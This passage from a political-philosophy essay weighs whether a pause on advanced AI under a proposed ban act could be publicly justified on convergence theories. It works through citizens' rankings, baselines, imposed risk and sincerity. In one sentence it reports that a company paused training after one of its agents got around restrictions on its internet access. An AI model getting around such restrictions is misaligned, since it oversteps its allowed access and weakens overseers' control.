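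Part of the medical objection also holds. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He sells AI, so his prediction calls for caution, but some scientists without his financial interest are also hopeful. A patient is mistaken if she believes, like the manager of the rural clinic, that the Act would shut down all medical AI. But a theorist can't show that she is wrong to think that curing her illness will require a much more capable general system. If she has only three years to live, even a short pause would be a serious loss to her.

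Vance made the economic case against regulation at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and told the other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Better evidence about prosperity could in principle support or undermine his warning. The clinic manager's other objection, that the state has no business telling peaceful people what they may investigate, doesn't depend on such evidence, because she would still object if the Act made everyone richer.

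Few people believe in liberty so absolutely that they would let a neighbor keep a leaking tank of poison gas. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the state may forbid activities that impose serious risks on others if it compensates the people the prohibition disadvantages. A libertarian who agrees with him could accept a pause that paid researchers for their lost work, provided she thought the danger was serious. Whether she prefers no rule to a pause therefore depends on how large she thinks the risk is, as well as on her principles. An anarchist who thinks no state may ever use force is harder to accommodate, but she would rank no rule first on every subject, so her objection applies to every coercive law and not only to restrictions on AI.

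Schultz-Bergin answers her with an argument from Gaus. People who disagree about almost everything still see themselves as agents who make plans and act on them. Since nobody can carry out a plan while starving, each has a strong reason to accept some basic provision against starvation. The same argument seems to apply to extinction, which would end everyone's plans. But this gives a citizen a strong reason to accept protection only from a danger she believes in, and Schultz-Bergin adds that such reasons still compete with her other ones.

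Vance also gave people a reason to distrust federal regulation. In Paris he said that when a large established company calls for safety rules, the public should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the company. The Act would create a federal department with power to reject any advanced model, and a citizen might expect its officials to favor the firms they know best, or the president's friends. Agencies have sometimes come to serve the industries they regulate, so that expectation isn't a gross error. But it would be a gross error to think the Act was written simply to suit the companies, since it could dissolve them. Many people who distrust Washington also distrust Silicon Valley, and they have to decide which they would rather leave in charge.

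The most common defeater may be simpler than these. A citizen who thinks the danger is negligible, like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study and perhaps Speaker Mike Johnson, can reject a pause without any deep objection to federal power. She would still have this defeater if a theorist persuaded her that the warnings were an honest mistake rather than a hoax, as Trump calls them.

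### Excluding unreasonable objectors

Convergence theorists limit who is owed a justification. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham explains that Gaus requires a law to be justified to all "good-willed moral agents", meaning people who see others as free and equal and want to live with them on fair terms. This excludes sociopaths, pure egoists, and fundamentalists who want to suppress other reasonable views. Citizens don't have to accept the public justification principle itself, and they can disagree widely about what fairness requires.

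This excludes an executive who believes his next model has a one in ten chance of killing everybody and builds it anyway because his shares will go up. He is risking other people's lives for his own gain. But it doesn't exclude the developer in the example if she thinks the risk is tiny or that her model will save millions of lives. It also doesn't exclude a libertarian who would give everyone else the same freedom she claims for herself.

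A supporter of the Act might argue that anyone who would expose strangers to a serious risk without their consent fails to treat them as equals. This is partly right, but it applies only to people who believe the risk is serious or who avoid evidence that it is. If a supporter could exclude all the sceptics by calling them reckless, an opponent could exclude all the supporters by calling them indifferent to the sick. Each side would then conclude that its own policy was justified to every reasonable person. Gaus's low standard is useful because it prevents these exclusions, which means that the Act must still be justified to most of its real opponents.

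### Weighing the degree of coercion

Gaus also held that more coercive laws are harder to justify. Mandatory testing before release leaves a developer free to do nearly everything she did before, though it takes time and money. A pause stops part of her work for a while, and a permanent ban stops part of it forever. An objection that defeats the ban may therefore be too weak to defeat the pause, and one that defeats the pause may be too weak to defeat testing. A libertarian who preferred no rule to any of the three would have to explain why even testing was too great an imposition.

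This also suggests a way to answer some objectors. If the developer objects most to the prospect of prison, Congress could replace prison with fines, and she might then prefer a pause to no rule. But weaker penalties may deter fewer people. A company that expects to earn billions from a new model might simply pay the fine, and the security-minded citizen could then decide that the pause was no longer worth having.

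It is also hard to say how coercive a law is. Is it more coercive to threaten a few thousand researchers with 20 years in prison or to impose a small tax on everyone in the country? Lister (2011) argues that reasonable people will disagree about how to measure coercion, and therefore about which laws are eligible. The test is supposed to work even when people disagree, but they would have to agree on how to measure coercion before they could apply it.

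Gaus argued against highly redistributive economies because of how much coercion they involve. He assumed that higher taxes would lead to more evasion and so require more force to collect. In *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, the philosopher Paul Bou-Habib replies that the evidence is mixed, and that some studies comparing countries find less evasion where taxes are higher. People's willingness to pay depends partly on whether they think the system is just.

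Something similar may be true of a pause. If most developers resent it, the government will need inspectors, informers and long sentences to enforce it. If they think it is fair and trust their rivals to comply, a little monitoring might be enough. Very large training runs need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, so the government would have to watch relatively few sites. But even a gently enforced pause has to be justified to each engineer it stops, and an engineer who objects may not be comforted that few others do.

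### Why a developer might want a pause that binds everyone

Perhaps the developer would prefer a pause to no rule if she thought about what no rule would mean for her. She would be in a race, and might keep working on a system that frightens her because her competitors would build it anyway. A law that stopped them all could give her something she wants and can't get by stopping alone.

Suppose a pause that binds everyone would lower the probability of catastrophe by $d$, while stopping alone would lower it by only $d_1$. Let $L$ be what the developer would lose in a catastrophe, $C$ the cost to her of waiting, and $M$ what she would lose to rivals who kept going. She refuses to stop alone but accepts a pause for everyone when

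$$d_1L < C+M \qquad\text{and}\qquad dL > C.$$

The term $M$ disappears from the second condition because her rivals have to stop too. Suppose she loses 1 unit by waiting, 4 more if her rivals beat her, and 100 in a catastrophe. If stopping alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point, she gains 0.5 and loses 5. If a general pause lowers it by three points, she gains 3 and loses 1. She can therefore race today and want a law against racing without contradicting herself.

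Her ranking would then be T, P, N, B. The pause and testing would both be eligible, while the ban would remain ineligible. The six citizens would choose the pause over testing by four votes to two.

Schultz-Bergin makes a related point about the value of coordination. In his example, people who disagree about where to eat still gain from eating together, and as others settle on one rule, a person holding out for a different one has more reason to join them. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a diner who eats alone mostly harms himself, while a company that keeps racing can take its competitors' customers and may endanger everyone else.

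Statements by AI companies' leaders give this reply some support. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer AI to develop more slowly, but that adversaries abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace. In September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

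Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. His views on regulation have shifted before. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous. We can't infer a stable ranking of policies from any one of these statements.

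Both men committed at once to admitting evaluators, which a company can do without falling far behind, but left the pace of progress to be coordinated with others. People who wanted a binding slowdown but couldn't safely start one alone would behave this way, and so would people who found it useful to endorse a slowdown they didn't expect to happen. A better test would be whether they supported a specific bill that bound their own companies as well as their rivals.

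The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to make a slowdown possible. It is more direct evidence that some people who build these systems have the preferences the reply depends on.

Companies have also stopped some work without a law requiring it. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. In December, Anthropic voluntarily decided to delay pretraining its next model. So waiting while competitors continue isn't always too great a burden, at least for a few weeks. But an open-ended delay is a much greater burden than a short one, and these decisions don't show that either company would accept a pause lasting until a new federal department had finished its rules.

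Other leaders disagree. ETV Bharat reported that in September Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If he has thought this through and isn't making a gross error, his competitors' support for a binding pause doesn't give him sufficient reason to accept one. On the convergence view, Amodei and Altman can't accept a law on his behalf, and a company can't accept one on behalf of its engineers.

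The reply also doesn't answer the objections of people who aren't in the race. The translator who hopes AI will cure her son has no competitor to fear, and a pause on every laboratory is worse for her than a pause on one company, because then nobody will be looking for the cure. The libertarian's objection to force doesn't depend on how many people the law restrains. For anyone worried about China, a pause that binds only Americans doesn't end the race. An international agreement would come closer to what the reply describes.

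### Boettcher's case against the asymmetry

Some philosophers, including James Boettcher in *Against the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification* (2015), think convergence theorists give objections too much power. Convergence theorists demand a justification when the state passes a law that restricts people, but not when it fails to pass one. Boettcher challenges this assumption using their own generous standard for what counts as a reason.

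Boettcher's argument draws on a Marxist theory of structural coercion, which holds that a society's property arrangements can force people to act even though no individual threatens them. A worker who owns nothing but her ability to work must sell it to a business owner. Boettcher doesn't ultimately endorse the theory, but his argument requires only that a reasonable person could hold it. That makes the theory intelligible, and convergence theorists say that intelligible reasons count. If they do, a citizen might have a sufficient reason to object to the *absence* of a law.

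A translator with a weak union, whose employer is about to replace her with software, might say that the state already helps coerce her, since its courts enforce the property and contract rights that leave her without a livelihood. If she has a defeater for having no rule and the developer has a defeater for the pause, both options fail the test. Boettcher calls this a problem of incompleteness. Convergence theorists often complain that shared reasons are too few to settle political questions, and he argues that their model has the same weakness.

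Defenders can answer that there is a presumption against state coercion, so when people can't agree, the state should leave them alone. Boettcher considers this presumption ambiguous because it depends on what counts as coercion, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

He proposes a model, inspired by Rawls, that combines elements of convergence and consensus but doesn't give objections extra weight. In this model, a fair procedure can give a democratic decision some legitimacy even if citizens never fully agree on the arguments or the conclusion. In the country of six, a five-to-one vote for the pause could be legitimate if the majority had met the requirements of public reason. The developer then couldn't dictate policy to everyone else. But the state could imprison her under a law she has no sufficient reason to accept, which convergence theorists adopted their principle to prevent.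 A fair procedure is unlikely to satisfy anyone who already found that unacceptable.

### The welfare state as a parallel

Convergence theorists face a similar difficulty over the welfare state. *The welfare-convergence dilemma* (Li and Wong, 2025) examines Vallier's claim that everyone has sufficient reason to accept social insurance, which includes unemployment benefits, pensions and health coverage. Vallier argues that people fear losing what they need to live, that many poor people suffer misfortunes they couldn't control, and that welfare programs help citizens trust the state.

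Li and Wong argue that moderately idealized citizens can intelligibly reject each of these arguments for the welfare state. For instance, the argument from fear compares the welfare state to an insurance company, but people who buy private insurance can usually decide how much cover they want, while taxpayers can't. Someone who doesn't mind risk may have to pay for much more protection than she would have chosen. Li and Wong conclude that convergence theorists can't uphold both their conception of justification and the legitimacy of the welfare state.

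A pause on advanced AI resembles compulsory insurance against catastrophe. Everyone has to wait longer for medicines and other benefits, and nobody can choose a shorter delay. A retired teacher who is content with her life may find the delay easy to accept, while a patient with three years to live may find it disastrous. But a person who goes without health insurance mostly risks her own health, whereas a developer who goes ahead with a dangerous model also puts other people at risk. The case for compelling the developer is therefore stronger than the case for compelling someone to buy health insurance, though only for citizens who accept that the model is dangerous.

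Li and Wong allow that social insurance may be in the eligible set, since people could prefer it to having nothing, so they don't claim that convergence leads to anarchy. But they think too many other arrangements would also be eligible. If a society chose social insurance, the choice would depend on many non-moral factors, and the result could be at most a modus vivendi. The same problem would arise in the country of six if the developer came to prefer the pause to no rule. The pause and testing would both be eligible, and the majority's preference would decide between them.

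That seems a less serious problem than having no eligible law. Gaus never claimed that public justification would pick out one best law, and if everyone has sufficient reason to accept both laws, it isn't obviously wrong for a vote to decide. The security-minded citizen would get her second choice, but she would still have a reason of her own to prefer it to no law. Advocates of the real Act have the harder task of showing that the pause is eligible.

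### Citizens who reject the test itself

One version of Steven Wall's objection that public justification defeats itself is aimed at convergence. Convergence theorists say it is authoritarian to impose a law on someone because you are sure the law is right. Yet they would impose laws because they are sure their own test of legitimacy is right, although reasonable people reject that test. Billingham sets out the objection with an example about pollution that is easy to adapt.

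Suppose Senator Reyes and Senator Cole are both convergence theorists. Reyes thinks that a respectable amount of reasoning would lead every citizen to see a serious danger in superintelligence and to prefer the pause to no rule. Cole thinks she overestimates how much citizens would agree, because the evidence is contested and some would still reject the pause. Both accept the public justification principle, but they disagree about how much a theorist may correct citizens' actual views. If Reyes votes to impose the pause anyway, she relies on a standard that Cole reasonably rejects.

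Convergence theorists could require a law to pass every test that any reasonable citizen accepts. Cole's protest would then be enough to stop the pause. Wall argues that hardly any law could satisfy so many different tests, so this requirement would lead back to anarchism. The alternative is to let Reyes follow the test she believes is correct. Wall thinks this makes her as authoritarian as a senator who imposes the true religion.

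Billingham defends the second option. He argues that convergence theorists promised to impose only laws that each person has sufficient reason to accept by her own standards, not to respect everyone's beliefs about legitimacy. Reyes claims that the developer's own values, together with information the developer could easily get, support the pause, so she isn't asking anyone to adopt her values. If she is right, the pause respects the developer even though Cole denies that it does. Billingham compares this to the theory that unanimous consent makes a law legitimate, which could be true even if some people who consented to the law never accepted the theory.

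Billingham recognizes a problem with this reply. One of his characters believes that everybody would become a Christian after moderate reflection, and that laws enforcing Christian morality are therefore justified to everyone. She can defend her view exactly as Reyes does. Billingham answers that there is a truth about how much a theorist may correct people's beliefs, and that she is wrong about it. Many committed atheists have thought hard about Christianity, so it isn't plausible that they reject it only because they haven't reasoned enough.

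The answer is consistent, which is all Billingham sets out to show, but it gives Reyes little guidance. In her case, too, some people have thought hard about the danger and still don't believe in it. Billingham says that legislators should consult people who think a law isn't justified to them, because their objections are strong evidence that someone has misapplied the test. Suppose the developer, who has worked on these systems for ten years and read the same reports as Reyes, tells her that even a binding pause would be worse than no rule. Reyes can still conclude that the developer is wrong about her own reasons, but a different estimate of the risk wouldn't be enough to support that conclusion. She would need to find a particular mistake in the developer's reasoning.

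## Whether having no restriction also needs justification

In the hypothetical country of six, the developer can block a pause that the other five want, because Gaus compares every proposal with having no rule. None of the five can block having no rule. The longtermist may think that unrestricted development will probably end in extinction, but on Gaus's view nobody owes her a justification for it. The developer deserves this advantage only if leaving something alone needs less justification than forbidding it.

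### The presumption against coercion

Gaus starts from the idea that nobody is naturally under anyone else's authority. Schultz-Bergin explains that this means people begin free to act on their own judgment. A common rule takes away some of that freedom, so whoever imposes it has to justify it, but people don't have to justify merely using their freedom. If the justification for the rule fails, everyone goes back to doing as they think best.

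In *A Theory of Freedom* (1988), the philosopher Stanley Benn imagined a man splitting pebbles on a beach. A passer-by may wonder what he is doing, but he doesn't need a good reason to carry on, whereas she would need one to handcuff him to make him stop.

Most people would probably agree with Benn about the pebbles, but this doesn't commit them to as strong a presumption against coercion as convergence theorists want. *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* (Lister, 2010) distinguishes a weak presumption from a strong one. Under the weak presumption, the state should do nothing if the reasons for and against a law are evenly balanced. Under the strong one, it should do nothing even when the reasons favor the law, as long as one reasonable person can deny that they do. Benn's example supports only the weak presumption, because it shows that the passer-by needs a good reason to use her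 handcuffs, but not that the man must agree the reason is good.

A theorist has to add a claim about equality to reach the strong presumption. According to Billingham, Gaus does this by holding that all moral persons have equal authority to interpret what morality demands of them, so none may force her interpretation on another.

### Why unanimity needs a starting point

Lister points out that when everyone must agree, it matters a great deal which option counts as doing nothing, because the country keeps that option whenever agreement fails. Under majority rule it doesn't matter, because if most citizens prefer the pause to no rule, the pause wins whichever of the two the country has now.

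Lister (2010), in *Public justification and the limits of state action*, distinguishes three presumptions against coercion and argues against all three. He also argues that people can arrive at different starting points by describing the same policies differently. Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, gives the example of a ban on smoking in bars. Taken alone, the ban fails if one reasonable citizen would rather not have it. But if the choice is between strict smoking laws, mild ones and none at all, which would let passengers smoke on planes, everyone might prefer even the strict laws to none. A majority could then legitimately vote for the ban in bars.

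Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could try the same thing by packaging the pause with the laws on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. They could then ask the developer whether she would prefer the package to a country where anyone may build a bomb. She would, so the pause would pass even though her view of it hadn't changed. Lister objects that this lets a law people can reasonably reject pass because it is bundled with one they can't. Gaus's rule that unrelated laws should be judged separately doesn't reliably prevent this. If a single citizen would accept state control of uranium only if the state controlled AI just as strictly, the theorist would have to judge the two laws together.

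Lister also worries about degrees of coercion. If all coercion needs justification, additional coercion presumably does too, so everyone must prefer each law to any less coercive one, not merely to having no law. Even if the developer accepted a pause because it would stop her rivals too, a majority could no longer choose it over testing, because she and the security-minded citizen would still prefer testing.

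Gaus rejects this stricter test because he thinks it confuses showing that a law is better than no law with showing that it is the best one. Lister thinks that anyone who applies the public justification principle directly to coercion has to accept the test, although it gives the most libertarian reasonable citizen almost dictatorial power. He seems to be right that applying the principle this way requires the test. It is hard to see why moving from no rule to required testing should need everyone's agreement, while moving from required testing to 20 years in prison needs only a majority's.

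### Justifying laws or justifying reasons

Lister's own solution is to apply the requirement of acceptability to legislators' reasons instead of to laws. A review of his book *Public Reason and Political Community* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his distinction between two models. In the coercion model, every reasonable citizen must be able to accept the law itself, and if one can't, there is no law. In the reasons-for-decisions model, legislators leave out any reason that some reasonable citizen can't accept and decide on the basis of the others.

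The nurse believes that only God may make a mind greater than ours. Under the reasons-for-decisions model, an atheist's objection removes her belief from the debate, but legislators can still debate the pause on grounds of survival, medicine and jobs. If they conclude that those considerations favor a pause, they may pass one. The developer may think that they weighed the considerations badly and that a pause is worse than no rule, but that disagreement doesn't make the law illegitimate.

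So the model doesn't treat inaction as the default. In *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, Boettcher sides with Lister and would apply the test to political decisions about society's main institutions.

Lister acknowledges that removing reasons can also require a citizen to support coercion. His example is a liberal who opposes hate-speech laws because of a philosophy of personal autonomy that others reasonably reject. She has to set that philosophy aside, and the remaining reasons may require her to support a law that she conscientiously opposes. A man who believes that humanity exists to create minds greater than its own could face a similar problem. If that belief is his only strong objection to a pause, he may have to support imprisoning people for work he considers sacred. Convergence theorists will regard this as a reason to keep the coercion model, in which his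 objection counts, but they then have to defend that model's starting point.

### Imposing a risk without consent

Benn's man on the beach owes nobody a reason because he isn't hurting anyone. Suppose splinters from his pebbles are flying toward some children. Now he does owe their parents a reason, and a lifeguard who looks on isn't obviously neutral. Supporters of a pause can make a similar argument about AI:

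1. People who develop the most advanced AI systems expose others to a chance of grave harm.
2. Those others have not consented to it.
3. Anyone who exposes people to a chance of grave harm without their consent owes them a justification.
4. So a state that permits this development is not neutral, and has to justify permitting it just as it would have to justify a ban.

Opponents can dispute the claim about grave harm by pointing to disagreement over the size of the risk. Take the two estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, spread them evenly over the rest of the century and treat them as risks of death. The sceptics' 0.12% comes to roughly 1 in 60,000 a year, about a seventh of an American's chance of dying on the roads. The worried group's 20% comes to about 1 in 400, more than 20 times the chance of dying on the roads. (An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone,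 and no single company is responsible for the whole risk, so these comparisons are rough.)

Since a convergence theorist can't correct either estimate, he has to say whose counts. The developer owes the retired bus driver nothing if her own estimate decides whether she is imposing a grave risk, but a great deal if the bus driver's does. The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack would look at the question from the bus driver's side. In *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that a person who resists mistreatment doesn't have to justify herself by appealing to what the wrongdoer cares about. But Mack was writing about people who behave nastily, and a developer who sincerely expects to save lives is hardly one of them. His argument also creates a serious problem for a convergence theorist, because if the state may stop the developer whatever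 her own standards imply, it no longer needs to show that she has sufficient reason to accept the pause.

The claim about consent is harder to dispute. Many people have accepted a chatbot's terms of use, but those terms cover data and payment, and a catastrophe would also kill people who had never used one. If citizens consent through their representatives when Congress chooses not to pass a ban, then the developer would also consent to any pause that Congress passed. The translator might accept the risk for the sake of her sick son, but she can't accept it on the bus driver's behalf.

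Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, however, and nobody could drive to work if she first had to justify herself to every pedestrian. Legal scholars and philosophers have tried to explain what makes ordinary risks acceptable. George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), pointed out that drivers endanger one another to about the same degree, whereas a pilot who flies over houses endangers people who don't endanger him. Sven Ove Hansson suggested in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. A driver can also buy insurance and compensate anyone he hurts.

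The risk from superintelligence looks different in these respects. Now that the bus driver has retired, she hardly endangers the developer. The developer would also die in a catastrophe, but unlike the bus driver, she chose to run the risk. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The everyday cases therefore show that the third premise should be narrowed to grave and one-sided risks, not that it is false. Under Hansson's condition, the developer could still argue that advanced AI will benefit the bus driver enough to be worth the danger. The bus driver disagrees, so they are again disputing the size of the risk.

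A pause also imposes risks, since the translator's son may die of his disease if it delays a cure. Although the disease would kill him, Congress would have done more than fail to save him, because a pause forcibly stops people who are trying to find a cure. That is more like holding back a lifeguard than like not being a lifeguard. Holding her back could still be right if she meant to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach him, but only if there really were swimmers in the way. By the argument's own third premise, the state therefore owes the boy and his mother a justification for a pause, just as it owes the bus driver one for permitting development. The argument can take away the special status of having no rule, but it doesn't give that status to a pause.

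Even if the developer owes the bus driver a justification, it isn't obvious that the state does. Convergence theorists ask for coercion to be justified, and Boettcher defines coercion as a powerful agent's use of enforceable constraints to determine someone else's will. A developer who endangers the bus driver leaves her free to do everything she did before, and a state that permits this doesn't force her to do anything.

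But people also expect the state to justify some things it does without force. Boettcher discusses the philosopher Colin Bird's example of a government that uses the profits of a voluntary lottery to promote a controversial ideal of the good life. Nobody has to play or listen, yet citizens can object that the government is acting in their name. President Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence is open to the same objection. Merely permitting superintelligence is less open to it, since a state permits many things that it doesn't endorse.

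The bus driver can find more support in Gaus's own belief in equality. He thought unjustified coercion was wrong because one person forces her judgment on another who has equal authority to judge. If a developer proceeds because she is confident that the danger is tiny, she risks the bus driver's life on her own judgment. If the developer may object to going to prison because of a senator's estimate of the risk, the bus driver seems to have a similar objection to possibly being killed because of the developer's estimate. A convergence theorist can still say that only force matters, but then needs a reason for caring about force that doesn't apply equally to danger.

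### Property and contract

The state also uses force when it permits AI development. If protesters walk into a data center to stop a training run, the police will arrest them, and if a supplier fails to deliver the chips it promised, a court can make it pay. Lister notes that in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the Supreme Court treated the enforcement of a private contract as an act of the state. The contract barred Black people from buying a house, and the Court held that the Constitution didn't allow state courts to enforce it. (Later courts have seldom extended the ruling to other kinds of contract.)

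A pause on AI could still be more coercive than having no rule. Lister once argued that an additional law can reduce the state's coercion in some respects. When a state outlaws domestic assault, for instance, it stops punishing people who come to a battered spouse's defense. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, replied that this doesn't hold in general, since a ban on watering lawns wouldn't entitle anyone to turn off a neighbor's sprinkler. A pause is more like the ban on watering. Protesters who broke into a data center would still be trespassing, and a developer who defied the pause would also face prison. Courts would probably refuse to enforce contracts for a forbidden training run, but otherwise the pause would add to the state's coercion.

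Defenders of the presumption can also say that everyone has sufficient reason to accept some system of property, since it protects a bus driver's home as well as a developer's data center. On this view, the developer doesn't need separate permission for each use of her own computers. But property rights don't permit every use of what someone owns. A homeowner may not fill his cellar with dynamite next door to a school. Whether a developer's property rights include training a system that might kill her neighbors depends on how dangerous the system is and whose estimate of the danger counts, so the appeal to property can't settle the dispute over imposed risk.

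### Making the pause the baseline

Suppose the country of six decides that developers must justify themselves to the people they endanger, and so treats a pause as the default, which needs no justification. American law already uses this kind of default for some products and the opposite for others. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, while a publisher can sell a new book without asking anyone.

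The citizens' rankings are unchanged, but an alternative is now eligible only if everyone prefers it to the pause. Only the developer prefers having no rule to the pause. She and the security-minded citizen prefer testing to the pause, and the religious citizen and the union member prefer a permanent ban to it. The longtermist and the precautionary citizen rank nothing above the pause, so either of them alone could block every alternative. No alternative is eligible, so the pause stays in place.

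If even one citizen ranks the baseline first, the eligible set is empty and the country keeps the baseline. The table applies this rule to each possible baseline.

| Baseline | Who ranks it first | What everyone prefers to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nobody | Testing | Testing |
| Testing | Security-minded citizen, developer | Nothing | Testing |
| Pause | Longtermist, precautionary citizen | Nothing | Pause |
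| Permanent ban | Religious citizen, union member | Nothing | Permanent ban |

The same six people, with the same reasons, end up with three different laws depending on the baseline. If the libertarian who prefers no rule to everything else joined them, no rule would also stand whenever it was the baseline. Majority voting among the original six always selects the pause, which beats no rule by five votes to one and beats both testing and the ban by four to two.

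When the pause stands in this way, nobody has shown that it is justified to the developer, who would still rather have no rule. Like the bus driver before, she has to live with an arrangement she has reason to reject, because too few people agree on a replacement. Richard Arneson's essay for Cato Unbound makes a similar point about whole political systems. Some people are horrified by a minimal state and others by a larger one, and a theorist who picks the minimal state because the two sides can't agree has chosen his baseline arbitrarily.

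Gaus replied in Cato Unbound's *Moral Equilibria* (2011), though he doubted he could help much. He compared a justified morality to a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's conduct is her best response to what the others are doing. A rule falls below someone's baseline if, when others follow it, her own best response is not to adopt it. This test is useful for moral rules that people have to make their own, such as keeping promises, but less useful for the pause, because Congress would back it with prison for those who didn't adopt it. The test also doesn't explain why the bus driver should have to live with the danger until there is a rule the developer is willing to follow.

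Lister concludes that public justification can't determine which laws have authority over people, because they will reasonably disagree about the baseline. He thinks it can only be an ideal that guides their decisions. A convergence theorist doesn't have to accept this conclusion, since she can defend a particular baseline and apply the test from there. But she can't derive the baseline from the test. An option would win from every baseline only if every citizen ranked it first, and the theory is meant for citizens who disagree. Before anyone can use convergence to judge a pause, someone has to decide on other grounds whether risking people's lives needs their acceptance as much as forcing them does, and whose estimate of the danger should count.

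## Whether the reasons must be shared, accessible and sincere

Even if all citizens agree on a baseline and prefer some restriction on AI to it, defenders of shared reasons would object if the citizens had too little in common. They ask whether people who rely on one another's private convictions are being honest, whether the state may use force for reasons that some citizens can't assess, and whether people who each accept a law separately are governing themselves together. If any of these objections succeeds, the nurse's belief that only God may make a mind greater than ours may not help to justify the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, even to her.

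### Relying on a reason one thinks is false

Jonathan Quong's objection, from *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), is about sincerity. Imagine that an atheist supports a pause on advanced AI only for the sake of people who might live in the distant future, while a Baptist minister supports it only because of what he reads in Genesis. She thinks his scripture is false, and he thinks that people who are never born lose nothing. Quong's argument would run as follows:

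1. A citizen should support a law only if she believes that it is justified to herself and to the other people it binds.
2. A law is justified to someone only if his reason for accepting it is sound, so its premises must be true as well as its logic valid.
3. The atheist and the minister each believe that the other's premises are false.
4. So each must believe that the pause isn't justified to the other, and neither can sincerely support it.

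They could avoid this problem only by finding a reason both accept. If Quong is right, convergence implicitly depends on the shared standards it was meant to do without.

Billingham accepts the first step in a weaker form. Nobody can check whether a law is justified to every adult in the country, so he asks only that citizens not support a law they believe can't be justified to at least one person. The rule is meant to prevent manipulation. If Alf supports a law knowing that Betty accepts it only because of false information, he is taking advantage of her mistake.

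Billingham rejects the second step. Following Christopher Eberle, he distinguishes whether an argument is sound from whether a particular person is rational to accept it. She is rational to accept it if she has looked for good evidence, listened to criticism and reasoned properly from what she already believes. Billingham calls a law "openly justified" to her if it follows in this way from her own beliefs and values, once a theorist has corrected her obvious mistakes. The atheist can see that the pause is openly justified to the minister, much as Deborah can see why Charles won't eat pork.

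Quong accepts that people can be rational in this sense, but he thinks sincerity requires more, because the atheist still believes that the minister's reason is no reason at all. Billingham replies with the example of a guaranteed income for the long-term unemployed. A follower of Robert Nozick supports it because she thinks private property would otherwise leave the unemployed worse off than if nobody had ever owned anything. A follower of Rawls supports it because it helps the worst-off members of society, and a Christian supports it because helping the poor is a biblical duty. All three believe the law is right, and each can follow the others' reasoning and openly disagree with it, so none of them seems to be deceiving anyone.

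Quong may still have a point about respect, since in the atheist's view the minister gives up some of his liberty for an illusion. But if the atheist disregarded his faith because she thinks it false, she would be deciding for him which of his convictions matter. Billingham's reply seems to succeed if, as he believes, a justification must address people as they are, but Quong doesn't fully agree with that.

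Billingham lets citizens rely on a neighbor's false religious belief, but not on a false factual belief that could easily be corrected. If a neighbor accepts the pause only because he mistakenly thinks it will close the data center down the road, the atheist can't count his reason. But if he accepts it because he puts the chance of catastrophe at 70%, she can, even if she puts the chance at 2%, since neither estimate is a plain mistake.

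### An atheist who quotes scripture

Rawls used the word "conjecture" for arguing from premises one doesn't hold. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he explained how a secular citizen might show a believer that his faith lets him accept a liberal political conception, even though he thinks it doesn't. Rawls required her to say openly that she doesn't share the faith and to explain why she is arguing from it. He hoped conjecture would bring people to a shared conception, which would then supply the reasons for particular laws. Convergence theorists can use conjecture more directly, to show a believer that his faith gives him a reason to accept a particular law.

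Suppose an atheist who works for an AI safety campaign speaks about the Act at a Baptist church. She reads a passage from Exodus 21 about a man whose ox has gored people before. His neighbors have warned him, but he hasn't penned it in, and if it now kills someone, he must die too. She tells the congregation that AI companies have also been warned, and that Congress should make them put safeguards in place before they build more powerful systems.

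In the open version of her speech, she begins by saying that she is an atheist and wants the Act because she is afraid of being killed. She thinks Exodus gives her listeners a reason of their own, and she asks them to tell her if she has misread it. This is conjecture as Rawls described it, and it satisfies Billingham's rule too. Quong wouldn't have to object either. He could say that the danger to the listeners' lives justifies the Act to them, and that the passage only helps them see it. But he would have to object if she knew that some listener had no reason to accept the Act other than Exodus.

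Suppose she reads the same passage but says nothing about her own beliefs. Most of her listeners will probably assume that she believes in it. She breaks Rawls's rule, but she may still satisfy Billingham's, since she thinks the Act is justified to her and doesn't think it unjustifiable to them. The passage means the same whoever reads it, but some listeners may accept her interpretation because they take her for a fellow Baptist who has prayed about it. Her silence seems harmless if they can judge the passage for themselves and she answers honestly when someone asks what she believes. It is much closer to manipulation if she is counting on their mistake.

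A deceptive campaigner could lie about herself or about the Act. If she claims that she found Christ while protesting outside a data center, she wrongs the people she lies to, but Exodus may still give them a sufficient reason to accept the Act. If she tells them that every scientist expects extinction within five years, she gives them a belief that a theorist would correct, so the support she wins with it does nothing to justify the Act. If she knows that they would have reason to reject the Act once they learned the truth, she also breaks Billingham's rule. Convergence theorists therefore have to judge her honesty separately from the law's legitimacy, because a liar can campaign for a law that every citizen has sufficient reason to accept.

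### Companies that would profit from a rule

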